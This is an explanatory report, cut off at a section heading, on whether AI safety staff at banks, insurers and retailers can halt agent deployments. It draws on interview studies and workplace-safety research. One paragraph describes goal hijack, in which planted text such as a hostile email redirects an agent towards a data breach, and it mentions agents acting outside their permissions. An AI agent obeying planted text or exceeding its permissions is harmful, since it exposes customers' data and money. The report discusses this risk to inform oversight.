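# How much authority AI safety engineers hold in ordinary companies that deploy agents

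## AI safety work in companies that deploy agents, and what counts as halting a deployment

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Banks, insurers, hospitals, retailers and software firms now run agents. Most rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, connect it to their records and use it to deal with customers. Some also employ people to find and reduce the harm their AI systems might do. Firms differ on whether these employees can halt an agent that worries them or can only report their concern, and people disagree about which arrangement works better.

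Agents are already common. Nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers across 28 countries said that agents play some decision-making role in their organisation, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). The survey was commissioned by SAS, a software company that sells AI products. Because "some role" could include minor decisions, the figure is better evidence of how widely agents are used than of how much they decide.

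### Agents, deployers and the risks of use

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent contains a language model with written instructions, some memory and a set of tools that carry out its actions. For example, when the model outputs a call to a payment tool, the tool moves the money.

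IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). A claims agent that can read every file but cannot make payments has a small action-space, even if it reasons freely. Adding a payment tool and a strict procedure would expand its action-space but reduce its autonomy. Autonomy also depends on how closely people supervise the agent, from approving every action to letting it work alone and perhaps auditing the log afterwards.

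The provider of an AI system is the organisation that built it, and the deployer is the one that uses it. The EU's AI Act gives each separate duties, as a security practitioner at a software company points out in the essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims agent on a rented model is both provider and deployer of that agent, though it still has little say over the model. It controls the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, the human checks, and the decision to run the agent at all, so its safety staff have to focus their arguments on these.

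Safety engineers at companies that deploy agents have plenty to argue about, because some risks appear only in use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate a computer as a person would. Deployment connects the model to real sessions, permissions and users, and how a company sets these up can account for a large share of the risk.

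In an attack that security specialists call goal hijack, someone plants text that an agent will read in order to redirect its work. The attacker can gain very little from a model with no inbox or customer files, but when the model is connected to both, a hostile email can lead to a data breach. IMDA's list of possible harms also includes errors, actions outside the agent's permission, unfair treatment of some groups and damage to connected systems. The severity of these harms depends on the agent's job. An agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer. A provider testing its model in advance cannot see most of these risks because it has neither the deployer's data nor its customers.

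Companies attend to some of these risks voluntarily. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of agent products, found that risks became easier to act on when they threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, safety in production or the needs of clients. The study covered developers, not safety staff, but its finding suggests that formal power would matter most for risks that harm someone other than the business.

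### Who does the work

Some companies outside the AI laboratories use "AI safety" in job titles. Deutsche Bank's *Head of AI Safety* (2026) is an advertisement for a director in Dublin to lead a central team that gives "hands-on enablement and advisory support" to colleagues who want to launch AI systems. Another bank's advertisement, *AI Engineering Safety Lead*, describes a job closer to what most people would picture an AI safety engineer doing. The tasks include setting standards for coding agents, assessing the security of tools and writing escalation paths, which are procedures for taking a disagreement or incident to someone more senior.

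More often the job has another title, such as *Head of Responsible AI*. Responsible AI is the usual corporate term for work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI. At Citi, which has given AI tools to more than 180,000 employees and is rolling out agents across the firm, part of the work falls to security staff. The duties of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Specialist EMEA* include securing agents "that can behave like insider threats". Banks also have model-risk staff, who check the quantitative models the bank relies on and can apply the same checks to AI.

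Survey results differ on which part of a company does most of this work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, includes a 2025 survey with the consultancy McKinsey that asked business leaders which function has primary responsibility for AI governance, meaning the rules and oversight for a company's use of AI. Information security was the most common answer at 21%, followed by risk and compliance (19%), dedicated AI governance roles (17%), data and analytics (13%), engineering (8%) and legal (6%). In 5% of organisations, no function had primary responsibility. The survey did not cover China.

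The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software firm Credo AI, places half of AI governance professionals in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Part of the gap arises because the McKinsey survey counts privacy under information security. Part of it is probably due to the sample, because a privacy association tends to reach privacy people. Many people doing this work came to it from another job. According to IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties.

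The roles are also new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work or build AI systems. In the earlier studies, the work fell to individual advocates who improvised. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly found specialised posts, including responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, though organisational support remains uneven. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and they most often examine fairness testing, explaining models and writing documentation. They document the profession's growth well but provide weaker evidence about who can switch off an agent.

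"AI safety staff" will serve here as the name for all these employees of a deployer, whatever their title.

### Authority and the things people confuse with it

Authority is a recognised right to make a decision that others must follow unless someone entitled to overrule it does. Influence is the ability to change a decision that belongs to someone else. A safety engineer who talks a product manager out of a launch has used influence, because the manager was still free to launch.

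Independence protects a person's judgement. It comes from a reporting line, pay, budget and job security that the people under review do not control. It is separate from authority, though the two are easily confused, and people often have one without the other. An adviser with a secure post and a direct line to the board may be unable to stop anything, while an engineer inside the product team may have the final say on a release even though the manager who wants it out decides the engineer's next bonus.

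Accountability means answering for the result. Stanford HAI's definition covers legal liability, ownership of the system, decision rights and escalation, which a company can assign to different people. In one of IMDA's case studies, for example, PwC Singapore built a set of agents that draft sections of internal reports. The "use case owner", who wants the tool, remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, a third team builds and monitors the system, and the users check each draft. The risk team has influence, but nothing in this allocation gives it a veto.

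Management writers have long described this split as one between line and staff roles. A line manager runs a product or operation and answers for its results. Someone in a staff role advises or checks line managers without commanding them.

Many large companies, especially banks, add a finer scheme called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) released it in 2020 as an update of the "three lines of defense" and has since revised the wording. The first line delivers products and services and manages their risks. The second line helps manage those risks by providing expertise, monitoring them and challenging the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two are doing and answers to the board. Most AI safety staff are in the second line. Those who work inside a product team are in the first, and the IIA allows companies to blend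 the first and second lines.

According to the IIA, the second line is "never fully independent from management", even where its head reports to the board. Internal audit is independent, but to remain so it must make no management decisions. An auditor who could veto a launch would share responsibility for the launches that went ahead, and could not then judge them impartially. Any power to stop agents therefore has to belong to the first or second line, whose staff are at best partly independent. The model does not specify whether they should have it, because the second line's job is to "challenge" the first, which could mean writing a critical memo or blocking a deployment.

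### Four kinds of halt

"Stopping the agent" can mean at least four different actions, and a person may be able to take one but not the others.

The most straightforward way to halt a deployment is to refuse to launch the agent, either permanently or until someone fixes a fault. No customer has used the agent yet, so the company loses only time and the gains it expected.

Attaching conditions lets a launch go ahead in a smaller form. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore and another of IMDA's cases, did this with an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It may diagnose the fault in another 30%, but an engineer must sign off before it acts. It may not touch the last 10%, which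 includes security changes. Such conditions halt part of an agent's deployment, and they are often easier to win than a refusal because the product team still gets its launch.

Stopping a running agent means interrupting its work, for instance by revoking its credentials. By then employees and customers may depend on the agent, and some tasks will be half done.

A rollback withdraws the agent or returns it to an earlier version. It does not undo actions the agent has already taken, so payments it has made stand until someone recovers them.

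### A scale for comparing cases

Job titles are a poor guide to any of this, so the sections that follow use a four-level scale. It is a device of this text and comes from no standard or survey. At each level, AI safety staff

1. give a view only if the product team wishes to hear it;
2. must have their say before a decision, but the product team may ignore it;
3. must sign before the agent goes ahead, and a named senior manager can overrule them;
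4. can stop the agent alone, and only the chief executive or the board can reverse that.

At levels 1 and 2, safety engineers can only influence the decision to halt a deployment. Authority starts at level 3, where they have a right to stop, meaning they can halt a deployment without first getting the consent of the manager who owns the product. The same engineer can have different levels of authority over different kinds of halt. For example, a company might require an engineer's safety signature before launch (level 3) but never consult that engineer about the agent once it is running (level 1).

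The scale measures permission to stop an agent, not the technical ability to do it. A safety lead at level 4 may have the authority but need to call an operations engineer who has the right password and can cut the agent off in seconds, but who has no authority to make that decision.

An invented case illustrates the levels. An insurer wants an agent to pay small claims. In testing, it pays 8 of 400 claims without proof of loss, a rate of 2%. The insurer handles 5,000 such claims a week, averaging 300 dollars each. If that rate holds, and every payment without proof counts as wrong, the agent will make about 100 wrong payments a week, worth 30,000 dollars. The product manager expects the agent to save 40,000 dollars a week in handling costs, which would leave the company 10,000 dollars ahead. The safety engineer objects that eight failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true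 rate could plausibly be from 1% to 4%, and above roughly 2.7% the wrong payments would cost more than the agent saves. She wants a rule that sends any claim without proof to a person.

At level 1, the manager may never show the safety engineer the test results. If she hears about them anyway, she can send a message, but the agent launches on Monday whether or not anyone answers it.

At level 2, the manager must consult the engineer. She writes down her objection and her proposed rule, the manager replies that the company gains 10,000 dollars a week, and the agent still launches on the same Monday. The difference is a dated record that she raised the problem, which may matter later if the losses grow.

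At level 3 the agent cannot launch without her signature, and she withholds it. The manager can accept the rule or take the dispute to the head of claims, whom the insurer has authorized to overrule her. The head of claims may well side with the manager, but he has to review her figures and put his own name to the decision. Each week of argument costs the company the expected saving, so both sides have a reason to settle, and a likely result is a launch with her rule in place.

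At level 4, the safety engineer refuses and the launch stops. The head of claims cannot overrule her, so either the team adds the rule or someone takes a dispute over 10,000 dollars a week to the chief executive, which few managers would want to do. If her level 4 authority also covers running agents, she can stop the agent after launch too. But if it had run without the rule for three weeks by then, about 300 wrong payments, some 90,000 dollars in total, would already have gone out, and neither stopping the agent nor rolling it back would recover them.

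## The view that AI safety staff mainly advise

On one view, AI safety staff have very little power. They may have a title, a small team and a place in the launch process, but a product manager sets the launch date and decides whether a problem is serious enough to delay it. That would put them at level 1 or 2 on the four-level scale. The best support for this view comes from people who did this work between 2019 and 2023, under names such as "responsible AI" and "AI ethics", and described it to researchers. Most of them worked at technology companies, before agents were common. Their accounts are now dated, and only part of what they describe applies to a bank or retailer that runs agents today.

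### Who gave the accounts

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on 26 interviews with people at 19 organisations that built or used AI. The interviews took place in late 2019, when responsible AI was barely a profession. Eleven of the 26 people did the work as volunteers on top of their official job, and 14 did it alone.

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave an outside view of ethics work.

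For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023, when some of those companies were hurrying to put generative AI into their products. The researchers left out legal and policy teams because they wanted the people closest to the product, so their sample is missing some of the people whom product teams were most likely to obey.

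### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues found that few people openly opposed ethics work. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money that any fix needed. An ethics worker who wanted a dataset relabelled sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own budget. If the fix threatened the launch date, the team tended to say it had no time.

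Escalation often failed too. A former ethics worker at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a launch. Vice-presidents have little incentive to back a delay, because they have to explain the missed deadline and nobody sees any harm the delay prevents.

Late consultation made all of this worse. Product teams often came to the ethics staff when the model was already trained and the launch was close. By then, an objection that could easily have changed the design early in the project meant postponing the launch, which is what product managers least want to do. Interviewees who had joined projects at the design stage reported better experiences, and several thought that leaders should make early review compulsory.

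Written procedures did not always help. One applied scientist worked at a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a high-priority product three months before it shipped and being instructed, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same scientist described a product team that refused to give ethics staff access to the version customers would use, so they had to write their own scripts to collect its output.

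Ethics staff also struggled to prove their case. Technology companies make decisions using metrics such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had few metrics of their own. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. Without it, the company carried on as before, so the burden of proof fell entirely on the people who wanted a change. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor the research set a threshold.

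Careers depended on the same metrics, and volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues had trouble fitting their ethics work into their performance reviews. Yet several companies created a full-time team only because volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

Because ethics staff could rarely give orders, they depended on knowing the right people, and frequent reorganisations kept breaking those ties. The intern's team had three bosses in three months. A formal right to sign off a launch would belong to the post and could survive a change of boss, but a friendship with a product manager helps little once that manager has moved to another team. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interview. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a colleague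 was informally asked to carry on part of the work as a volunteer.

Objecting also carried personal risk. One man had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left it because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He told Ali and colleagues that people in such jobs come under pressure to tell a team to stop a project, though they are often too junior to make that decision. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

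### What staff won and where they stopped

Ethics staff did achieve some things. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems, and much less over fixing them. Measuring a problem barely affects the product team, but fixing it may remove a feature or delay a release, which gives the team a reason to object. One ethics team got its fairness measure built into the tool its company used to compare versions of a product, but then had difficulty getting people to act on the results.

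The ethics staff's biggest gain was the release review. At some companies it began as a voluntary step that ethics staff went from team to team to promote, and it became compulsory once leaders backed it. Once the review was well established, a product team had to submit documents such as a risk assessment and test results, and named reviewers approved each stage. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch and left slower repairs for a later release. On paper this is level 3, but the interviewees described the reviews as giving ethics staff more weight in a negotiation, and the product team usually still had the last word.

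In one dispute, an ethics team reviewing a generative AI product wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point. After some discussion, it kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system, where changes mattered least to the product team.

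Ethics staff had the most influence when the company risked punishment from outside. Product teams yielded most readily to legal requirements, and one interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. A public scandal had a similar effect for a while, because managers wanted the problem gone and let ethics staff do what they thought necessary. Otherwise, ethics staff had little leverage. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fairness would noticeably hurt the product, there was "just virtually no way" to get the work done. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software term "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product fit to release.

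Some of the staff thought this was right. Several told the researchers that their job was to supply good analysis and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. So some people at level 2 would have turned down a promotion to level 4.

Others wanted much more. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how an imaginary AI company could do better. Several groups asked for a power to veto an AI system. They wanted this power spread widely among individual employees with whistleblower protection, internal oversight committees, investors and board members, and they wanted a veto to stand regardless of other considerations. That goes beyond even level 4, where the chief executive or the board can still reverse a halt.

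The workshop is better evidence of frustration than of what would work. The participants had chosen to attend, they came from universities, government and civil society as well as companies, and they were redesigning a hypothetical company. A veto that nobody can reverse also leaves no remedy when the person using it is wrong, which will sometimes happen if every employee has one. The idea has lasted nonetheless, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues for a binding veto by comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the review boards that approve research on human subjects. It argues that in each case the power to refuse applies at a specific decision point, such as a shipment or the start of a study, and that recommendations alone have failed to restrain people with a strong motive to go ahead. None of the three closely matches the position of a safety engineer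 paid by the company that wants to launch.

### More posts, same priorities

Interviews from 2019 to 2023 could reflect a temporary low point in a young profession. The review by Deng and colleagues provides a way to check, because it covers studies from 2019 to August 2025, most of them published in 2023 or later.

A lot has changed on paper. Besides the specialised posts, the newer studies describe steering committees and oversight boards that bring several departments together. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Leading firms have written responsible AI criteria into their purchasing and product development, so a tool must meet a risk threshold before it goes live. In a few companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which would have solved a problem Rakova's volunteers complained about.

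Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, about three quarters, report that companies often rank this work below other AI development. The complaint appears in the earliest papers and in those from 2024 and 2025. Teams are short of people because managers assign engineers to building models first. They work to product teams' schedules, which often leave time only for a superficial test. When an improvement would cost money or delay a launch, leaders frequently push back. Startups do worse than large technology companies. Deng and colleagues found that review boards remain fairly rare and that many lack clear authority.

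The figure of 120 counts every paper that mentions the problem, whether two of its interviewees had met it or all of them, so it can't be used to estimate the share of companies where the work comes second. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. Low priority also doesn't necessarily mean low authority. Every launch could require approval from a team of two with a tiny budget, though with forty launches a year and no time to test them, the team would probably approve most of them.

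The review does establish that companies added posts and committees without giving the work a matching rise in priority. They were adding roles and rules while the people in those roles kept describing the same obstacles. That pattern is odd if companies create safety posts to change their decisions, and sociologists have an old explanation for it.

### Posts that exist for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments and procedures that seem to have little effect on the work. They argued that much of this formal structure exists because society has come to regard it as the mark of a properly run organisation. The usual explanation had been that it helps to coordinate complicated tasks. An organisation that creates the expected posts gains legitimacy. Investors lend to it more readily, the public and the state are satisfied,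 and it is more likely to survive, even if the posts do nothing for the product. Meyer and Rowan include safety departments among the units that organisations value whether or not they contribute measurably to output.

Such a post becomes a problem when doing the job as described would interfere with production. A safety department that inspected everything would slow the factory down. The organisation would lose legitimacy if it abolished the post and efficiency if it let the post operate fully, so it keeps the post separate from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The department stays on the organisation chart while work goes on much as before, and managers avoid looking closely at the gap because an inspection would produce a record of it. This doesn't require anyone to be cynical. The arrangement depends on good faith, and the people in the post may believe in it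 more than anyone.

Their signs of decoupling include vague goals, missing performance data, mostly ceremonial inspections, and heavy reliance on getting along with people. Ali and colleagues found most of these signs in their interviews. They also distinguish between a policy that nobody follows and one that people follow but that has little effect on outcomes. In the second case, a company can complete every review and form and still ship the product it would have shipped without them. Ali and colleagues argue that AI ethics is prone to this second problem because its results are hard to measure.

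Two of their findings fit the theory especially well. A director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company in public for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but Meyer and Rowan would predict a team that outsiders have heard of and product managers have not.

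The theory is hard to confirm because a weak but real post looks much the same from outside as one that exists for show. Any new adviser depends on personal relationships, has few agreed measures of success and loses most arguments over expensive decisions, so those signs can't settle which kind of post it is.

A better test is whether the company makes different decisions because it has a safety engineer. In an invented example, a retailer's safety engineer reviews 30 agents in a year and asks for changes to 20 of them, and the product teams change eight. That 40% success rate is little evidence of her influence unless we know what the teams would have done without her. If they had already planned all eight changes, she had no effect. If they at first refused five of them and gave way only after her review, she has some authority, though not much.

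It also matters what happened to the 12 requests that the teams turned down. Recording who refused each one and why, and checking later whether the engineer was right, would suggest that a company wants the advice, since a company that wants only the appearance has reason to avoid keeping such a record. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a simple version, a count of how often a product crosses a warning threshold on a bias measure and is approved anyway. Few companies would want to publish that number, but even keeping it privately would be a good sign.

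By this test, at least some of the posts in the interviews were real. The applied scientist who heard that the findings would not matter also described the dispute over the generative AI product, in which the product team first refused and then made some concessions. Ali and colleagues likewise reject the idea that ethics work was only for show. They found that changes did happen, but unevenly, depending on who raised the issue and who happened to be listening. This pattern fits influence without authority. Nobody in these studies compared similar launches with and without an ethics adviser, though, so the share of posts that changed nothing is unknown.

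### What carries over to a bank or retailer

People with a grievance have more reason to talk to a researcher, so the interviews may overstate how powerless staff were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and they found some interviewees through earlier ones, which tends to gather people who think alike. But the interviews could also understate the problem. Many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the worst stories may be missing. It is also hard to attribute all the findings to resentment, because some staff were content to advise and some product managers had never heard of an ethics team. Selection probably makes the interviews a poor guide to how common powerlessness was, but it gives little reason to doubt that the launch deadlines, late consultations and reorganisations happened as described.

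The type of company matters more, at least for a bank. The interviews were mostly with technical and product staff at firms that sell technology, and Ahlawat and colleagues excluded the lawyers who, according to their interviewees, could stop almost anything. In a bank, much of the AI safety work belongs to compliance, legal, security and model-risk teams, some of which were rejecting proposals long before AI. We can therefore infer little about a bank's model-risk officer from a finding that engineers with "ethics" in their title lacked power at a social media company. Deng and colleagues also report that arguments based on regulation work best in organisations with established legal and compliance functions.

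Banks may still be prone to decoupling. The few studies in the review that looked at regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out. A bank might well require its safety engineer's sign-off without giving her time to examine what she is approving.

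The focus on fairness is another limit, for banks and retailers alike. Many of the interviewees were arguing about whether a model treated groups of people equally. Experts disagree on how to measure that, and fixing it may require an expensive new dataset. Many agent failures are easier to count. The insurer's engineer in the earlier example could calculate the weekly cost of the wrong payments, and her fix needed no new data or retraining. So safety staff at a deployer should win more often than the interviewees did when the agent's mistakes cost the company money. But when the agent wrongly refuses honest claims, the company may save money while customers bear the loss. The engineer would then have to prove that doing harm was unprofitable, as the intern did.

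Agents are the biggest unknown. Deng and colleagues warn that there is still little research on responsible AI work with generative systems, and that findings about older systems may not carry over. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), which draws on 16 interviews at 12 companies, suggests one possible difference. At four of the companies, experiments with agents were ahead of production use. Companies struggled to verify that an agent's work was good enough to rely on, so they still required human review. A safety engineer who asks for a delay in this situation is asking a company that is already cautious. But the study also found that human review becomes harder to keep up as agents produce more, so this advantage may not last. The study recruited participants through professional networks that favoured people who already knew AI well, and seven of the 12 companies were large.

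The older interviews also centre on launches, because that was when the ethics staff had something to review. An agent can change after launch whenever someone gives it a new tool or rewrites its instructions, and a product team may not consider that a launch. An adviser who in 2022 heard about products late could hear about these changes even later, or never.

A retailer with a small compliance department is probably the closest match to the companies in these interviews. Its product managers set the launch dates, its safety staff are new and few, and no regulator routinely examines its shopping assistant. Suppose the assistant raises sales but gives worse answers to the 2% of customers who write in another language. The fix would take two months of engineering, the legal risk is low, and the affected customers are too few to noticeably change total sales. An adviser who couldn't stop the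 launch would most likely fail to persuade the company to fix the problem first, for the same reasons the fairness manager gave in 2023.

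## The view that advisers can steer decisions without formal power

Occupational safety staff on building sites, in factories and at energy companies have worked under a similar limit for about a century. Most of them cannot order a manager to do anything. Many researchers who study them, including some who have done the job, think this arrangement is roughly right. They believe the manager who runs the work should be responsible for its risk, and that a good adviser changes the manager's decisions through knowledge, trust and access to important meetings. If they are correct, an AI safety engineer at level 2 might gain more from a good relationship with the product manager than from a right to stop.

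Evidence about workplace safety staff needs some care when applied to AI safety staff. A site manager knows the people who might fall off the scaffolding, and everyone can see a broken leg, but a bank's product manager will never meet most of the customers an agent could harm, and some of those customers won't find out that it harmed them. Workplace safety staff also have legal support. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from RMIT University in Australia, recounts how Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required companies to get expert help, which gave safety staff a "legal hook" for their advice. A retailer's AI safety staff may have no comparable law to cite for much of what they recommend.

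### Why the manager should own the risk

On a building site, the danger comes from how people do the work, and the manager decides the schedule, equipment and crew. An adviser who visits once a week knows less about the job and controls none of it. The situation is similar for an AI agent that handles claims, because its product manager picks the tools, approves the instructions and hears the complaints.

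Safety decisions are also rarely about safety alone, since they usually involve engineering, operations or money too. Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, discuss this in *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. Rae points out that a lawyer can tell a manager what the law says and leave it there, but a safety adviser has no separate subject of this kind. If the insurer in the earlier example sends every claim that lacks proof to a person, that choice also affects how many people it needs and how long customers wait.

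Handing the decision to a specialist may even make the manager less careful. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, the safety researcher Hale argued in 1995 that when safety staff act as controllers, they tend to blame people and managers become evasive. When they coordinate safety on behalf of a busy manager, the manager may start to see it as someone else's job. A product manager who knows the safety engineer must approve the agent could likewise hand it over half-tested and leave her to find the faults.

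This argument assumes that a manager who is responsible for a risk will be affected if it goes wrong. That is doubtful when customers bear the loss, as they do when an agent wrongly refuses honest claims.

### Trust before rank

*Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviewed more than 100 publications from 30 years and identified four ways safety staff deal with the rest of an organisation. They challenge decisions by speaking up, asking probing questions or, in extreme cases, whistleblowing. They use authority, which may come from senior managers, the safety system or specific decision rights. They influence people through personal relationships and an understanding of the business, and they form alliances with line managers and frontline workers. Safety staff in this research therefore use authority as well as persuasion. The review also found little empirical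 work on what safety staff actually do, so the evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests.

The same three researchers then published *Benefactor or burden* (2018), based on interviews with 13 senior safety professionals at one energy company. All 13 considered relationships more important than formal authority. They could make a manager comply by citing a legal duty or a company policy, but they believed, reasonably, that this would damage the relationship and reduce their influence in later dealings with that manager.

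Although the interviewees put relationships first, they still wanted authority to fall back on when persuasion failed. They also felt a moral duty to draw the line between safe and unsafe work, while insisting that safety was the line manager's responsibility. Their persuasion may have worked partly because managers knew they had this authority, but the study cannot settle this. Rae concedes in the episode of The Safety of Work that when everyone interviewed has the same employer, the views they share could come from the company.

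### How an adviser gets a decision changed

The most detailed account of persuasion at work is *In Their Profession's Service* (2013), in which the management researcher Thibault Daudigeos studied safety managers at a French construction multinational. Provan and Rae discuss the study in The Safety of Work's *How do safety professionals influence?* and name the company as Vinci. Over 18 months, Daudigeos observed building sites and interviewed 40 people at eight subsidiaries, including top managers and site workers. He then did 18 more structured interviews, choosing subsidiaries that differed in size, region, profits and accident record.

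The tactics he found can be arranged as a campaign that starts outside the company. The adviser makes contacts at competitors, regulators and professional bodies, and can then point out that a rival already does what the adviser is proposing. Inside the company, the adviser gets to know powerful managers and lets other people see that these managers listen. A site manager who ignores the advice then has to wonder who else supports it. These contacts also get the adviser into discussions about design and purchasing that safety staff would otherwise miss.

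The adviser next fits the argument to the listener, telling one manager that the change will save money and another that it will finish the job two days sooner. Stories about a site where the idea worked also help. If a manager still resists, the adviser switches to the risk of legal trouble. The adviser also works through existing routines, such as audits, accident investigations, work permits and design reviews, and can use the company's buying power to change how subcontractors behave.

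Some of these tactics come close to deception. One safety professional wanted a site manager to replace a building material with a safer, more expensive one. A government report had found no information suggesting that the original material was harmful, but the safety professional told the manager only that there was a government report on its health effects. The manager switched materials. A manager who later reads the report has good reason to doubt the next warning.

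Rae has a different worry, which is that a talented persuader can win when wrong. He and Provan have found that people defend ineffective safety activities with the same shifting arguments, saying first that the activity works, then that the law requires it, and then that changing it would mean changing the whole system. Quiet persuasion also gives others few chances to check the claim. The insurer's engineer at level 3 would at least have to show her figures to the head of claims.

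Daudigeos also found that safety staff's influence depended heavily on circumstances. They got little done when a business was short of money, or when it had few accidents and saw no need for anything new. After a bad run of accidents, they suddenly had much more say. If the same holds for companies that deploy agents, safety engineers will be most persuasive after an agent has already caused the kind of harm they were trying to prevent.

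### Which arguments managers accept

*How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021) asked 30 safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand to describe specific attempts to persuade a manager. The researchers collected accounts of 35 successes and 32 failures and sorted the methods into ten tactics. On the first attempt, the professionals mostly used "rational persuasion", meaning facts and logical argument. When they had to try again, they more often gathered allies or cited rules.

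In *Tactics to influence*, Madigan reports that business cases and solid evidence appeared more often in successful attempts at influence, while brief explanations and unsupported assertions were more typical of failed ones. The insurer's engineer makes a brief objection when she says that eight wrong payments are too few to estimate the error rate. She could turn it into a business case by saying that at an error rate of 4% the company would wrongly pay out 60,000 dollars a week to save 40,000, and that testing the agent on another batch of old claims would show whether that rate is likely. The manager would then have to explain a possible loss of 20,000 dollars a week if he refused.

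*Differences between managers' and safety professionals' perceptions of upwards influence attempts* (Madigan, Way and colleagues, 2022) compared a survey of 145 managers with an earlier survey of 385 safety professionals. The two groups largely agreed. Madigan told *Safety+Health* magazine in an *On Research* interview that both groups rated rational persuasion the most effective tactic and citing rules the least effective, though both said that safety staff often cited rules.

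Timing may explain why experienced safety staff keep using the method that appears to work worst. In the 2021 interviews, they tended to cite rules after a first attempt had failed, so they mostly used the tactic on managers who had already said no. Its success rate would be poor even if it were the best thing to try at that stage. The survey may also understate the tactic's effect, since few managers would say that threats move them more than reasons.

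Madigan and her colleagues have come to think that citing rules to persuade managers has a worse reputation than it deserves. *When Is Legitimating Legitimate?* (Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2023) found that safety staff chose when to cite rules according to the hazard and the company's culture. Telling a manager what the law requires can be a good argument when the adviser's job is to help the company obey the law.

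The low rating also seems to clash with the interviews with AI ethics staff, who said that product teams gave way to legal requirements more readily than to anything else. Both can be true, because a manager can comply without being convinced. Provan calls this "reluctant compliance" in The Safety of Work episode on influence and warns that the resulting changes may not last. That is a serious drawback when workers must keep up a safe habit every day, but it matters much less when the aim is to stop an agent, because an agent that hasn't launched does no harm even if the product manager resents the delay. The surveys are therefore a better guide to getting an agent designed well than to getting one stopped.

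Going over a manager's head also appears to work against advisers. Bunner, Prem and Korunka (2020), in *How do safety engineers improve their job performance?*, surveyed 251 Austrian safety engineers, who have no authority to issue directives. Engineers who relied on rational persuasion reported more support from management and, through it, better job performance. Pressure and appeals to a higher manager brought no such benefit, although a strong reputation as an expert reduced the harm they did. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a supportive manager makes rational persuasion easier. The survey also measured how well the engineers did their tasks, not whether fewer people got hurt.

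### Being there when the work happens

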